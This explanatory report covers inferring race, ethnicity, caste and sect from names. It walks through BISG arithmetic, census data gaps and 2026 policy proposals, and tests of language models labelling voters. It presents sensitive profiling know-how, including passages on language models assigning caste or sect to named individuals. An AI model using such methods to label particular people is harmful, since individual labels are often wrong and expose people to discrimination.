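# Inferring Race or Ethnicity from Names: Measuring Groups and Judging Individuals

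## What does it mean to infer race from a name, and why is it done?

Name-based inference means estimating a person's race or ethnicity from their name, alone or together with other data such as a home address. The result is usually a set of probabilities. A bank customer, for example, might be rated 70% likely to be Black, 25% likely to be White and 5% likely to belong to another group. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of the people who share a surname with that of a neighbourhood. Analysts mostly use it on records that do not state race, to find out whether one group fares worse than another. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) lists fair-lending enforcement, health research and the study of racial gaps in voter turnout among its applications. The same software can just as easily estimate the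 race of a single named person.

### Why names carry information, and why it is partial

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) point out in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* that nothing in the letters of a name ties it to a race. The link arises because families hand down surnames and parents tend to pick first names they know from their own language, religion or community. In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) write that names both tell people apart and sort them into locally important categories, often caste in South India.

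A surname can be a strong signal of ethnicity. In the 2020 census, 91% of people named Garcia said they were Hispanic, according to the Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). Spanish surnames are also unusually easy to work with because a few of them cover many people. The ten most common account for 14.2% of the Hispanic population, compared with 4.4% for the ten most common surnames among people who reported only White. Immigration keeps changing the surname tables, and nearly all the surnames that grew fastest between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian.

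Black and White Americans are much harder to tell apart by surname because of slavery. *Common Myths*, by the genealogist Siekman, explains that only some freed families took their enslavers' names, though many people assume they all did. Officials assigned names to others, some families had already used a surname for generations, and some chose a new one at emancipation. Black and White families still ended up sharing many surnames. Washington is the famous exception. CBS News reported in *Washington* that the 2000 census counted 163,036 people with that name, 90% of them Black. But *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found only nine majority-Black surnames among the thousand most common. Williams, at 46% Black, is more typical, and Black Williamses outnumber Black Washingtons nearly five to one.

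First names are of limited help in inferring race. Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York state from 1994 to 2012 had a first name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Even the most recognisable names are not exclusive to one group. In the same records, 80% of children named Jamal had Black mothers.

Colonial rule made names a less reliable guide to ethnicity in other places. In 1849 the Spanish governor-general of the Philippines ordered officials to distribute Spanish surnames to people who had none, so a Filipino family today may well have a surname that looks Mexican. In a large sample from the 1990 census, 61% of the people in Hawaii whose surnames were on the government's Spanish list said they were not Hispanic, compared with 4% in Texas. Gautam and colleagues note that settler governments in the United States, Canada and Australia forced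 Western names on Indigenous people, and these names don't identify them as Indigenous.

People's surnames can also change during their lives. After a woman takes her husband's surname, guesses about her race are based on the statistics for that name. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed authors of social science articles and compared their answers with software guesses. Of the women whose race the software got wrong, 15% had published under different last names, compared with 7% of such men. An adopted child may also have a surname from a family of another background. The racial makeup of people with the same name also varies by place. When Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list Asian surnames, the list included Lee, yet most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

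### Self-identified race, perceived race and ancestry

"Race" can refer to at least three different facts about a person. Self-identified race is what people report when asked, perceived race is what other people take them to be, and ancestry is where their ancestors came from. A study can go wrong by measuring one of these when its question is about another.

For most people, the race others infer from their name matches the race they identify with, but the two can differ. CBS News interviewed a White family named Washington that traces its ancestry to England in the 1700s. When Larry Washington took a college job in New Jersey in 1962, the family looked for housing by telephone and was always told that nothing was available. "When we showed up, there were plenty of houses," he recalled. A study of how landlords treat callers should count those calls as coming from a Black applicant, while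 a study of whether Black families own fewer homes should count the Washingtons as White.

Official statistics have moved between these meanings. Until the middle of the twentieth century, US census takers recorded race largely by looking at people, as KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* recounts, so the older figures are closer to perceived race than to identity. The choice of definition can more than double a count. PRB's *Changing the Way U.S. Hispanics Are Counted* puts the 1970 Hispanic population of five Southwestern states at 5.7 million by language, 4.7 million by surname, and 2.3 million by birth or parentage.

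Researchers studying how outcomes differ by identity, such as whether Black taxpayers claim a deduction less often, need self-identified race, while those studying discrimination by employers need perceived race, because an employer reading a résumé has only an impression to act on. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers in Boston and Chicago made-up résumés with randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

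The race people associate with a name also depends on more than population figures. Gaddis compared DaQuan and Jabari, two first names for which about 92% of the mothers in New York were Black. Of the mothers who chose DaQuan, 12.8% had some college education or more, against 56.8% for Jabari. Gaddis also asked 7,881 people online what race they associated with a range of names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the name was typical of the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5% of the time when it was typical of the most-educated. Birth records alone would not show that difference, and an experiment that used names typical of the most-educated Black mothers could understate discrimination because many employers would not recognize the names as Black.

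Lockhart and colleagues conclude that because guessing from a name ascribes race from outside, it suits studies of ascription but not studies of identity. Most users of BISG assume the opposite, and they have some grounds for it. The census tables behind the method come from people's own answers, and *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting probabilities are generally accurate as estimates of self-identified race. The objection is strongest against studies that assign a label to each person, and Lockhart and colleagues accept that name-based estimates work better in aggregate.

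Ancestry is the least common target in American work, but some researchers elsewhere try to infer something close to it. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* infers the "origin" of scientists' names and warns that this reveals neither self-identified ethnicity nor legal nationality.

### Why so many records leave race out

People infer race from names when their records don't include it, often because the law restricts collecting it. The FDIC, a federal bank supervisor, instructs its examiners that under US credit rules a lender "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race except in listed cases. The main exception is home mortgages, where the government requires lenders to collect the information so that it can monitor them. Lenders generally may not ask about race on applications for car loans or credit cards.

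In other cases, the agency never asks about race. The Internal Revenue Service does not collect taxpayers' race, McCartan and colleagues note. Most states, including California, do not ask for it when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a case study from Los Angeles. Florida and North Carolina do ask, which is why so many tests of these methods use voters from those two states. Some countries, including France, do not ask about race in the census.

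The usual argument for not asking about race is that an official who does not know an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate. But without that information, it is also harder to check for discrimination. McCartan and colleagues say American lenders face a dilemma, since the law forbids them to collect race "even as it demands fair treatment" by race. Surveying customers afterwards would give better data, but only for those who reply, and it is rarely practical for millions of old records. Analysts instead infer race from names and addresses because almost every file already has both.

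### One file, two questions

A bank might have a file of car loans that lists names, addresses and interest rates but not race. The bank uses BISG to estimate a *race probability* for every customer, such as a 70% chance that a customer is Black. The probabilities are *calibrated* if they match the actual rates, so that about 700 of every 1,000 customers given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. *Hard classification* replaces the probability with a single label, as when an analyst records a customer with a 61% chance of being Black as "Black".

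A *disparity* is a difference between groups in the rate or average of some outcome, whatever its cause. For example, Black customers might pay 7% interest on average while everyone else pays 6%. One possible cause is *disparate treatment*, which is treating a person differently because of their known or assumed race, as when a loan officer quotes a higher rate to an applicant whose name sounds Black. Another is *disparate impact*, where a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. For example, a bank might add a fee to all small loans when Black customers take out more of them, and be unable to show that the fee covers any real cost. How far the law covers such rules is disputed, and the CFPB, which regulates consumer lending, no longer follows the examination procedures that refer to disparate impact (CFPB 2026).

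Now the bank asks two things of its file. The first is "do our Black customers pay more?" Suppose 1,000 customers have a 70% probability of being Black and pay 6.7% on average, and another 1,000 have a 10% probability and pay 6.1%. If Black customers pay the same average rate in both pools, and other customers do too, only one pair of rates fits:

- 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 6% = 6.7%
- 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 6% = 6.1%

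So Black customers pay 7% and other customers pay 6%. The bank has found a gap of one percentage point without learning the race of anyone in the file.

The second question is whether a particular customer is Black. For someone in the first pool, the best available answer is yes, which is wrong 300 times in 1,000. A larger file makes the answer to the first question more precise but doesn't make the answer to the second more accurate, because each customer still has only one name and one address.

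Labels can also distort estimates for groups. If the bank labels everyone in the first pool Black and everyone in the second pool not Black, it reports a gap of 6.7 minus 6.1, or 0.6 points instead of 1. Chasalow and colleagues prove more generally that, if names have no effect on the outcome once race and place are accounted for, giving each person a single label shrinks the measured gap within each area in proportion to the share of people mislabeled. They also tested labels on a simpler task, estimating the racial make-up of Florida's registered voters. Assigning each voter the single most likely race overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

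The bank's group estimate can also be wrong, because it assumes that Black customers get the same rate in both pools. Black customers who live in mostly White neighbourhoods are placed in the 10% pool, and they may be richer and get better rates than Black customers elsewhere. If so, the bank's figure will be off, however well calibrated the probabilities are.

### From surname lists to language models

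The early tools used only hard classification. The Census Bureau issued lists of Spanish surnames from 1950 onwards, and a name was either on the list or off it. For the 1990 version, the bureau attached names to about 7 million census records and tabulated how people with each surname had answered the Hispanic-origin question. *Building A Spanish Surname List for the 1990's* explains that users could now see that almost 60% of Silvas and under 1% of Browns said they were Hispanic, and could choose their own cutoff. Other groups were slower to get such tools. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum's *Asian American Ethnic Identification by Surname* (2000) noted that no Asian list had won comparable acceptance.

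Other analysts ignored names and used the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) traces BISG, which combines the two approaches, to papers that Elliott and colleagues published in 2008 and 2009. A 2018 extension called BIFSG added first names. Machine-learning researchers meanwhile trained models to infer ethnicity from the spelling of a name. Most recently, Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) applies general-purpose language models to the task without special training. Most of these models return a single group for each person, much as the 1950 list did. Chasalow and colleagues instead have a language model write the surname lists, then combine them with data on where each group lives to get back to probabilities.

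## How does the standard method turn a name and address into a probability?

BISG takes census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of people in a given neighbourhood, and combines them using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

### The formula and its assumption

For each racial group, the analyst computes:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(race | place) ÷ P(race)

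The vertical bar means "given", so P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(race | place) is the group's share of the neighbourhood, and P(race) is its share of the nation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for every group, then scales the results so they add up to 100%.

The formula comes from considering a resident picked at random from the neighbourhood. The chance that this resident belongs to the group is P(race | place). The chance that they belong to the group and also have the surname is P(race | place) multiplied by P(surname | race, place), the share of the group's local members who have the name. The census does not publish that share, so BISG assumes that surname and place of residence are independent within a racial group. Under this assumption, a surname is as common among Black residents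 of one neighbourhood as among Black Americans everywhere, so BISG can use the national share, P(surname | race), in place of the local one.

The census surname table runs in the opposite direction, from surname to race, and Bayes's rule turns it round:

P(surname | race) = P(race | surname) × P(surname) ÷ P(race)

P(surname) is the same for every group, so it drops out when the analyst scales the results, leaving the formula above. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) gives another version of the formula, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed in 2009. This version multiplies P(race | surname) by P(place | race), the share of the group's members who live in that place, and produces identical results.

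Dividing by P(race) avoids counting a group's national size twice, since the surname and neighbourhood figures both already reflect it. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are White, and one of them lives in a neighbourhood with exactly the national mix of 20% Black and 80% White. The address adds no information, so the probability that this person is Black should stay at 50%. Without the division, it would be 20%.

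### One surname in two neighbourhoods

Suppose a nation has only those two groups, and White people outnumber Black people four to one. Half the people with that same surname are Black, so the name must be four times as common among Black people as among White people. For example, 4 in every 1,000 Black people and 1 in every 1,000 White people might have it.

A neighbourhood of 20,000 people that is 5% Black has 1,000 Black residents and 19,000 White ones. Under BISG's assumption, 4 of the Black residents and 19 of the White residents have the surname, so a person there with the name has a 4 in 23 chance of being Black, or about 17%. In a neighbourhood of the same size that is 60% Black, 48 Black residents and 8 White residents have the name, and the chance is 48 in 56, or about 86%.

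The formula gives the same answers. For the first neighbourhood:

- Black: 0.5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.125
- White: 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.8 = 0.594

Dividing 0.125 by the sum of the two gives 17%. For the second neighbourhood, the figures are 1.5 and 0.25, which gives 86%.

If someone moves from the second neighbourhood to the first, their estimated probability of being Black drops from 86% to 17%, even though their name, family and identity haven't changed. The arithmetic is sound, because most people with this surname in the first neighbourhood are White. But a Black person with mostly White neighbours will get a low probability of being Black.

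Under hard classification, the analyst gives each person the most likely label, so all 23 people in the first neighbourhood are labelled White and all 56 in the second are labelled Black.

| | 5% Black neighbourhood | 60% Black neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| People with the surname | 23 | 56 |
| Black people among them | 4 | 48 |
| Probability of being Black | 17% | 86% |
| Most likely label | White | Black |
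| Black people counted by label | 0 | 56 |
| Black people counted by adding probabilities | 4 | 48 |

For this surname, the label changes from White to Black where the neighbourhood is 20% Black, although the probability rises only from 48% in a 19% Black area to 52% in a 21% Black one. If the analyst instead uses a stricter cut-off and labels only people with a probability of at least 90%, nobody with this surname gets a label in either neighbourhood, and all 79 drop out of the study.

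### Adding first names

First names can help separate groups that share a surname. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, give the formula for BIFSG, which Voicu proposed, and extend it to middle names. For each extra name, the formula multiplies each group's result by P(name | race), the share of that group with the name. If the person in the example has a first name twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability that they are Black rises from 17% to 30% in the first neighbourhood and from 86% to 92% in the second.

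BIFSG also assumes that, within a racial group, people's first names are unrelated to where they live and to their surnames. The assumption about surnames is doubtful for groups that combine people from several countries. An Asian American named Garcia is probably Filipino, and Filipinos have Spanish first names more often than other Asian Americans do. Because BIFSG ignores this link, it can understate the chance that someone named José Garcia is Asian.

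### Zero counts and missing surnames

Analysts often use census blocks, the smallest areas for which the census publishes counts, because finer geography usually gives better predictions. But an area this small may have no recorded residents from some groups. If the census recorded no Hispanic residents on a block, P(race | place) is zero for that group, and so is any product that includes it. In an example from Imai and colleagues, someone named Gutiérrez lives on such a block, and BISG puts the chance that this person is Hispanic at 0%, however strongly the surname suggests otherwise.

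A count of zero may be wrong because the census missed someone, because people moved in afterwards, or because the bureau alters counts slightly to protect privacy. Imai and colleagues used the voter files of Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and the Carolinas to check how often this happens. The files cover about 38 million people, most of whom had stated their race. Nearly a million of them, including under 1% of White voters but 20% of Asian voters, lived on a block where the 2010 census had counted nobody of their race. BISG's most likely label is wrong for all of these people, which raised its overall error rate from 14.5% to 16.9%.

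Their remedy, fully Bayesian BISG, treats the census count as an imperfect measure of the block's true make-up. It adds one person to every group's count so that no group starts at zero. Suppose the census counted 40 White and 10 Black residents on a block. Adding one person to each of five groups brings the total to 55, including one Hispanic person. If the name Gutiérrez is 500 times as common among Hispanic people as among everyone else, the odds that a resident with that name is Hispanic are 500 to 54, or a probability of about 90%. Without the adjustment, the probability would be zero.

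The method also uses information about other people in the file. It starts with the ordinary BISG guesses, then redraws each person's race in turn, counting the current guesses for their neighbours as extra residents of the block. Several people named Gutiérrez on one block therefore raise each other's probability of being Hispanic. In their tests, Imai and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds of redrawing and discarded the first 500.

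Some surnames are missing from the census table. In the same six states, about 2 million voters, or 5.9%, had a surname that matched neither the table nor the government's Spanish surname list. The share was 14% for Asian voters and 7% for White voters. For unmatched surnames, the standard software, a package called wru, uses the national racial make-up instead. P(race | surname) and P(race) are then equal and cancel out, so the person's probabilities match the racial make-up of their block.

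To fill the gap, Imai and colleagues built tables of last, first and middle names from the six voter files. When they tested predictions for a state, they left out that state's file so that they weren't testing the method on the same records used to build the tables. Together with the fix for zero counts, the new tables improved classification accuracy by about 14% on average across five groups, and by as much as 26% for Asian voters. The probabilities were about as well calibrated as before. The tables include only registered voters in the South, so they are probably weaker for recent immigrants and for communities concentrated in other regions.

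### When surname and place are linked

None of these repairs removes the assumption that surname and place are independent within a racial group. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that this assumption is often false. Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian residents of Manhattan, across the river, are much more likely to have Chinese surnames. BISG uses the national frequency of each surname among Asian Americans in both places. That frequency is too low for Korean surnames in Fort Lee, so BISG underestimates the probability that a resident with a Korean surname is Asian.

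To find out how much this matters, they computed all of BISG's inputs directly from the voter files, so that outdated or mismatched census data could not cause errors. In Florida, BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of them. It also underestimated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. But with census data adjusted to fit registered voters, BISG overestimated Florida's Asian and Pacific Islander voters by more than 25%.

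Greengard and Gelman correct the estimates with raking, a standard survey technique that adjusts a table until its rows and columns add up to known totals. The totals are the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the state voter file, and the racial make-up of the state's voters, from the Current Population Survey, a government household survey. Suppose BISG's probabilities add up to 900 Asian voters in a state where the survey shows 1,200. Raking multiplies every Asian estimate by 4/3, then rescales the estimates for each surname in each county so that they again add up to the number of voters in the voter file. It repeats these two steps until the estimates match both sets of totals. In Florida in 2020, this reduced the mean absolute error from 10% to 4%, and in North Carolina from 7% to 3%.

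Greengard and Gelman's equation works out to a single multiplier for each racial group across the whole state, which replaces the division by P(race). This makes the statewide totals match the survey, but a Korean surname gets the same adjustment in a heavily Korean town like Fort Lee as in one where most Asian residents are Chinese. Greengard and Gelman also find that the remaining errors still vary with county size. The method also needs a file that shows how many people have each surname in each place. A voter file shows this, but a lender's customer list covers only the people who borrowed from it.

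### What the census tables cover

The 2010 surname table gives the racial make-up of every surname that at least 100 people had. It covers about 160,000 names and about 90% of people with a recorded surname. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* prefers the census figures to those from a commercial voter database, even where the census figures are older, because they are based on over 230 million observations, compared with 51 million for the voter database.

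The table is much less detailed about race. RAND's version of BISG has six groups: American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, White and Multiracial. It cannot show whether Vietnamese borrowers pay more than Indian ones, because both are in the same group. Arab Americans also have no separate category, since federal standards long required agencies to count people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as White. Chasalow and colleagues designed their list-based method partly for groups like these.

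A 2024 revision of the federal standards added a Middle Eastern and North African category, which could eventually have appeared in the tables. But the White House moved the deadline for adopting the new standards to September 2029, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to change the questions on its largest survey in 2027.

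### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census, beginning in 2030. Every census since the first, in 1790, has covered race. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (Census Bureau, 2026), says that a count made to divide seats in Congress among the states "should be colorblind". *Race questions face new fight ahead of 2030 Census* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the bureau also expects a shorter form to encourage more people to respond.

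Some federal race data would remain. The American Community Survey, which questions a sample of households, and other surveys could still ask about race. The Census Bureau could also take race from government records, as it already does for some work. But Contreras reports that the bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people, or whether records would replace people's own answers.

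The rule is not final, and *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (Grossi, 2026) still described it as a proposal in mid-November. The bureau extended the public comment period to November 2 and had received more than 100,000 comments by then. An outside analysis of about 52,000 of them found that 86% opposed the overall proposal, which would also leave many noncitizens out of the population counts used to divide seats in Congress. The administration must send Congress its planned question topics by April 1, 2027, and Congress has the final say over the census. A new president in 2029 could also reverse the plan.

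If the rule takes effect, it will harm BISG's surname table most. Without people's own answers, the bureau could not make a 2030 table in the same way. The American Community Survey is a poor replacement because a surname that only 100 people have might appear in its sample once or not at all. Analysts would probably keep using the 2020 table, which would become less accurate as immigration and intermarriage changed who has each name.

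The neighbourhood figures would get worse too, though less abruptly. The American Community Survey can estimate the racial make-up of larger areas, but it samples too few households to describe a single block. Analysts would have to use bigger areas, which Imai and colleagues note tend to give less accurate predictions. The survey also depends on the census. Grossi writes that most government and private surveys use the census to make their samples representative, and without the race question they would lose that benchmark for race.

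Government records could fill some of these gaps, but only if they contain the race people reported for themselves. Civil rights advocates object that the change would give the government more power to decide people's race for them. If officials assigned the race in the records, BISG tables built from them would no longer predict self-identified race. And if the bureau filled in missing records by guessing race from names and addresses, the BISG tables would partly reproduce those guesses.

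If the census stopped collecting race data, researchers could still test BISG on the Florida and North Carolina voter files, but those cover only voters in two states, and there would be no full count against which to check national estimates. Many uses of BISG also need population totals. *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) gives the example of heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. The White total is larger, but the Black death rate was 21% higher. BISG could estimate race on a file of deaths, but calculating death rates also requires the number of people of each race in the population.

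### The end of employers' race reports

A second proposal concerns data about workers. Since 1966, private companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report each year how many men and women and how many people of each race they employ. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) describes the form, which divides workers into ten broad job categories. The reports cover about 50 million workers and go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against job discrimination.

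On July 21, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement and the related duty to keep records. The EEOC (2026) estimated that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year and said they were not necessary for enforcing the law. The commission could still request specific records when investigating a complaint, and state and local reporting laws would stay in force (Employment Law Worldview, 2026). The comment period closed in August with nearly 3,000 responses, according to Law360's *EEOC Plan To End Data Surveys Draws About 3K Comments*. The commission had not issued a final rule by mid-November.

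BISG does not use these reports, so ending them would not change its probabilities. The reports contain no names, so researchers cannot use them to test whether BISG is right about particular workers. But researchers who estimate a company's racial make-up from a staff list can compare the result with the company's own report, and they would lose that check. Some employers might also stop asking workers about their race once they no longer have to report it. Race would then be missing from more personnel files, so researchers would have to rely on BISG more often and would have less data to check it against.

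## What do machine learning and language models add?

A surname that is missing from the census table gives BISG no information, and BISG can only sort people into the groups the census counts. Machine learning eases both limitations. Older models recognised a name's origin from its spelling, while newer methods use language models trained on huge amounts of text.

### Learning from spelling

A few letters often indicate a surname's origin. Surnames ending in "dez" are often Hispanic, and those starting with "Zh" are more likely to be Chinese. A neural network can learn such patterns from a voter file in which people have stated their race. It processes a name letter by letter, updating a set of numbers that summarise the letters so far, and converts the final numbers into a probability for each group. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the voter's stated race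 and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. Because the network learns from pieces of names, it can also estimate probabilities for a surname that no census table lists.

Chintalapati, Laohaprapanon and Sood built a tool called ethnicolr this way in 2018, using Florida's voter file. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* reports that its accuracy, averaged across racial groups, was about 75%. Most Florida voters are White, so a network can label most of them correctly by labelling nearly everyone White. Xie's rethnicity (2022) countered this by giving smaller groups more weight in training. But a network trained as if all groups were the same size tends to overstate the chance that someone in an ordinary file belongs to a small group.

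NamePrism, which Ye and colleagues published in 2017, learned instead from 57 million contact lists. It gave each name an *embedding*, a series of numbers that works like a position on a map, with names close together if they often appear in the same contact lists. People mostly keep in touch with others of similar background, so neighbouring names tend to share an origin. NamePrism then sorted names into 39 nationality groups.

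Spelling helps most with uncommon surnames. Chasalow and colleagues used embeddings to fill gaps in the census surname table and measured the change in average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a method ranks a group's members ahead of everyone else. Among voters whose surnames were not in the table, the score for Hispanic voters rose from 0.73 to 0.84 in Florida and from 0.44 to 0.65 in North Carolina. The same method made results slightly worse for unlisted first names, many of which were initials or double names. Spelling also cannot distinguish between Black and White people who share a surname, such as Williams.

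These three tools are now mostly of historical interest. Each needed a large set of labelled names or contacts and had to be retrained for a new population or a new set of groups. General-purpose language models can infer race or ethnicity from names without such training.

### Asking a language model

The text used to train language models includes news, books and research articles that often mention a person's name alongside their ethnicity, religion or nationality. Dasanaike tested whether a model could use these associations when simply asked. The prompt gave a voter's full name and county and told the model to classify the voter as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. It included no worked examples, and Dasanaike did not tune the wording. The test covered 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with 2,500 from each group in each state.

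Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best of the six models. It labelled 83.8% of the Florida voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG, and the figures for North Carolina were nearly the same. In Florida, GPT-4o scored 78.5%, DeepSeek v3.2 76.2%, GLM-4.7 74.5% and GPT-4.1-mini 70.5%. The smallest model, GLM-4.7-Flash, scored 62.3%, which was worse than BISG. The models differed most on Black and Asian voters:

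| Share of each group labelled correctly, Florida | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini | BISG |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 90.6% | 86.8% |
| Black | 81.7% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 51.2% | 48.5% |

Gemini received more information than BISG, which used only surnames and counties. When Dasanaike gave Gemini only the surname and county, its accuracy fell to 76.0%, so half of its lead over BISG came from the rest of the name. Comparing Gemini with BIFSG, which adds first names, and using census blocks instead of counties would have been a harder test. Location had little effect on Gemini's accuracy, which was still 82.8% without the county.

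A model might do well simply because its training text included the voter file. This is plausible for North Carolina, which publishes its file online, but less so for Florida, which releases it only on request. Gemini did no better in North Carolina than in Florida, so memorised records probably don't explain much of the result.

Some of the smaller findings are less certain because they come from only 300 Florida voters. Accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 81.3% across six versions of the prompt. Adding the voter's party raised Gemini's score from 84.7% to 86.7%, a difference of six people. Party would also be a poor clue in a study of how race relates to voting, because the race labels would already reflect voting behaviour.

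### Why BISG looks worse on balanced samples

If a surname is common among both Black and White people and the county is mostly White, BISG rates White as more likely. In an ordinary file, that is the better guess. Dasanaike's samples had as many Black voters as White ones, so the same guess was wrong much more often.

Suppose a file is 65% White, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black and 3% Asian, and each method labels each group as accurately as in the table above. BISG would label about 81% of people correctly and Gemini about 88%. Gemini's lead would shrink from nearly 16 points to about 6.

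Dasanaike found a similar lead in a sample of 1,000 local elected officials, drawn from a dataset that was about 65% White. Gemini labelled 90.4% of the officials correctly from their names and cities, compared with a published score of 84.5% for BISG on the same dataset. Without the city, Gemini scored only 81.4%.

Balanced samples are still useful, because BISG could mislabel half the Black voters in a mostly White file and still have high overall accuracy. BISG's errors about Black voters also rose with neighbourhood income, while Gemini's did not clearly rise.

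### Caste and sect without an official table

Language models can also sort people into groups for which no surname table exists, but their accuracy varies widely by group. Dasanaike drew 500 voters from each of seven religious sects in Lebanon, where the voter register records each voter's sect. Gemini labelled 64.3% of them correctly, compared with about 14% for random guessing. It was correct for 97.4% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose surnames are distinctive, but only 12.2% of Roman Catholics, who share many surnames with larger Christian sects.

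In India, Dasanaike used four official categories: Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities), Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), Other Backward Classes, and everyone else. Gemini correctly classified 57.0% of 300 village council heads in Rajasthan and 74.0% of 300 landowners in Bihar. Many names in Bihar include a caste surname such as Paswan, and Gemini correctly identified 97.3% of the Scheduled Caste landowners there. In Rajasthan, where names have fewer such markers, it correctly identified 48.0% of the Scheduled Caste council heads.

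Gemini did far better with members of India's parliament who held seats reserved for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, choosing correctly between the two groups for 129 of 130 members. But these are public figures whose backgrounds may well have been mentioned in the model's training text, so the result is a poor guide to how it would do with ordinary people.

Estimated totals can look much more accurate than individual labels because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In a sample of Indian voters, Gemini put the Hindu share at 80.2%, against 79.8% in the census. It did worse where groups share names or one group is much larger than the others. It put the Baganda, Uganda's largest ethnic group, at 24.7%, against 16.5% in the census, and it identified almost none of Costa Rica's Indigenous people.

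Standard BISG requires official figures on the size of each group, and some countries don't have them. Lebanon, for example, has not held a census since 1932, partly to avoid reigniting conflict over the size of each sect. Even without such figures, anyone with a list of names can now type the categories into a language model's prompt and get a label for each person, including their caste or sect.

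A small model may be enough. Dasanaike had Gemini label 1,200 Florida voters, then trained small, freely available models on those labels. One with 1.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, correctly classified 79.7% of 300 other voters. On the same people, Gemini scored 83.3% and BISG 76.2%. In Lebanon, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 65.0% after training on 800 labelled names, compared with 75.5% for Gemini.

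Models of this size run on a home computer, so researchers can keep names private instead of sending them to an outside company. But then no company can notice or refuse a request to sort people by sect. Chasalow and colleagues will not share the Lebanese register they used, because it gives the sect of named individuals. A small model could still assign sects to the names on some other list, and it might get a third of them wrong.

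### Guessing nationality

Two studies from January 2026 asked a language model to choose among 99 nationalities. Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, compared GPT-4.1-mini with six models trained on about 60,000 labelled names. The best of the trained models, a simple classifier that used short runs of letters, was right 48.1% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini scored 75.9% when asked for an answer directly, 70.9% when asked to reason step by step, and 77.6% when told to review its first answer. Its lead was much smaller when the task was to name one of six world regions, where it scored 85.4% and the best of the trained models scored 78.0%.

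Some of the errors show that "nationality" was loosely defined. The model's most common mistake was to answer "British" for people labelled English. It also labelled a Kenyan named Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian, which may be a good guess about ancestry but is wrong about nationality. When the language model got the nationality wrong in the direct test, it named a country in the correct region, out of 14, only 43% of the time. That is barely more than the 41% for one of the trained networks, although Inoshita argues that the language model's mistakes tend to be near misses.

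Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, had the same model list famous people with the same or a similar name, then took the most common nationality among them as the prediction. Accuracy rose to 81.7%. The method works especially well if the people in the test are famous themselves, because the model can in effect look up the answer. The gain could be smaller for a list of ordinary customers.

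### Turning name lists into probabilities

List-powered BISG uses a language model for an easier task, listing surnames typical of each group. Chasalow and colleagues used Gemini, with separate prompts for subgroups such as Mexican, Vietnamese and Filipino Americans. They ran each prompt six times, requesting 300 surnames each time, and kept the 1,000 surnames per group that came up most often.

They then converted every surname in the voter file into an embedding and trained a small network to predict whether a name was on each list. The network's output is a *list score*. If Hernandez is on the Hispanic list and Fernandez is not, Fernandez should still get a high Hispanic score because the two names have similar embeddings.

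A list score measures how much a name resembles those on a group's list. It ignores the group's size, so a high score does not mean that a person probably belongs to the group. Lee and similar names got high Asian scores, even though Lee is mostly a White and Black surname in Florida. If 3% of voters are Asian and a surname is ten times as common among Asian voters as among other voters, only about 24% of the voters with that surname are Asian. In Florida, 17% of the voters whose surnames were on the Asian list were Asian.

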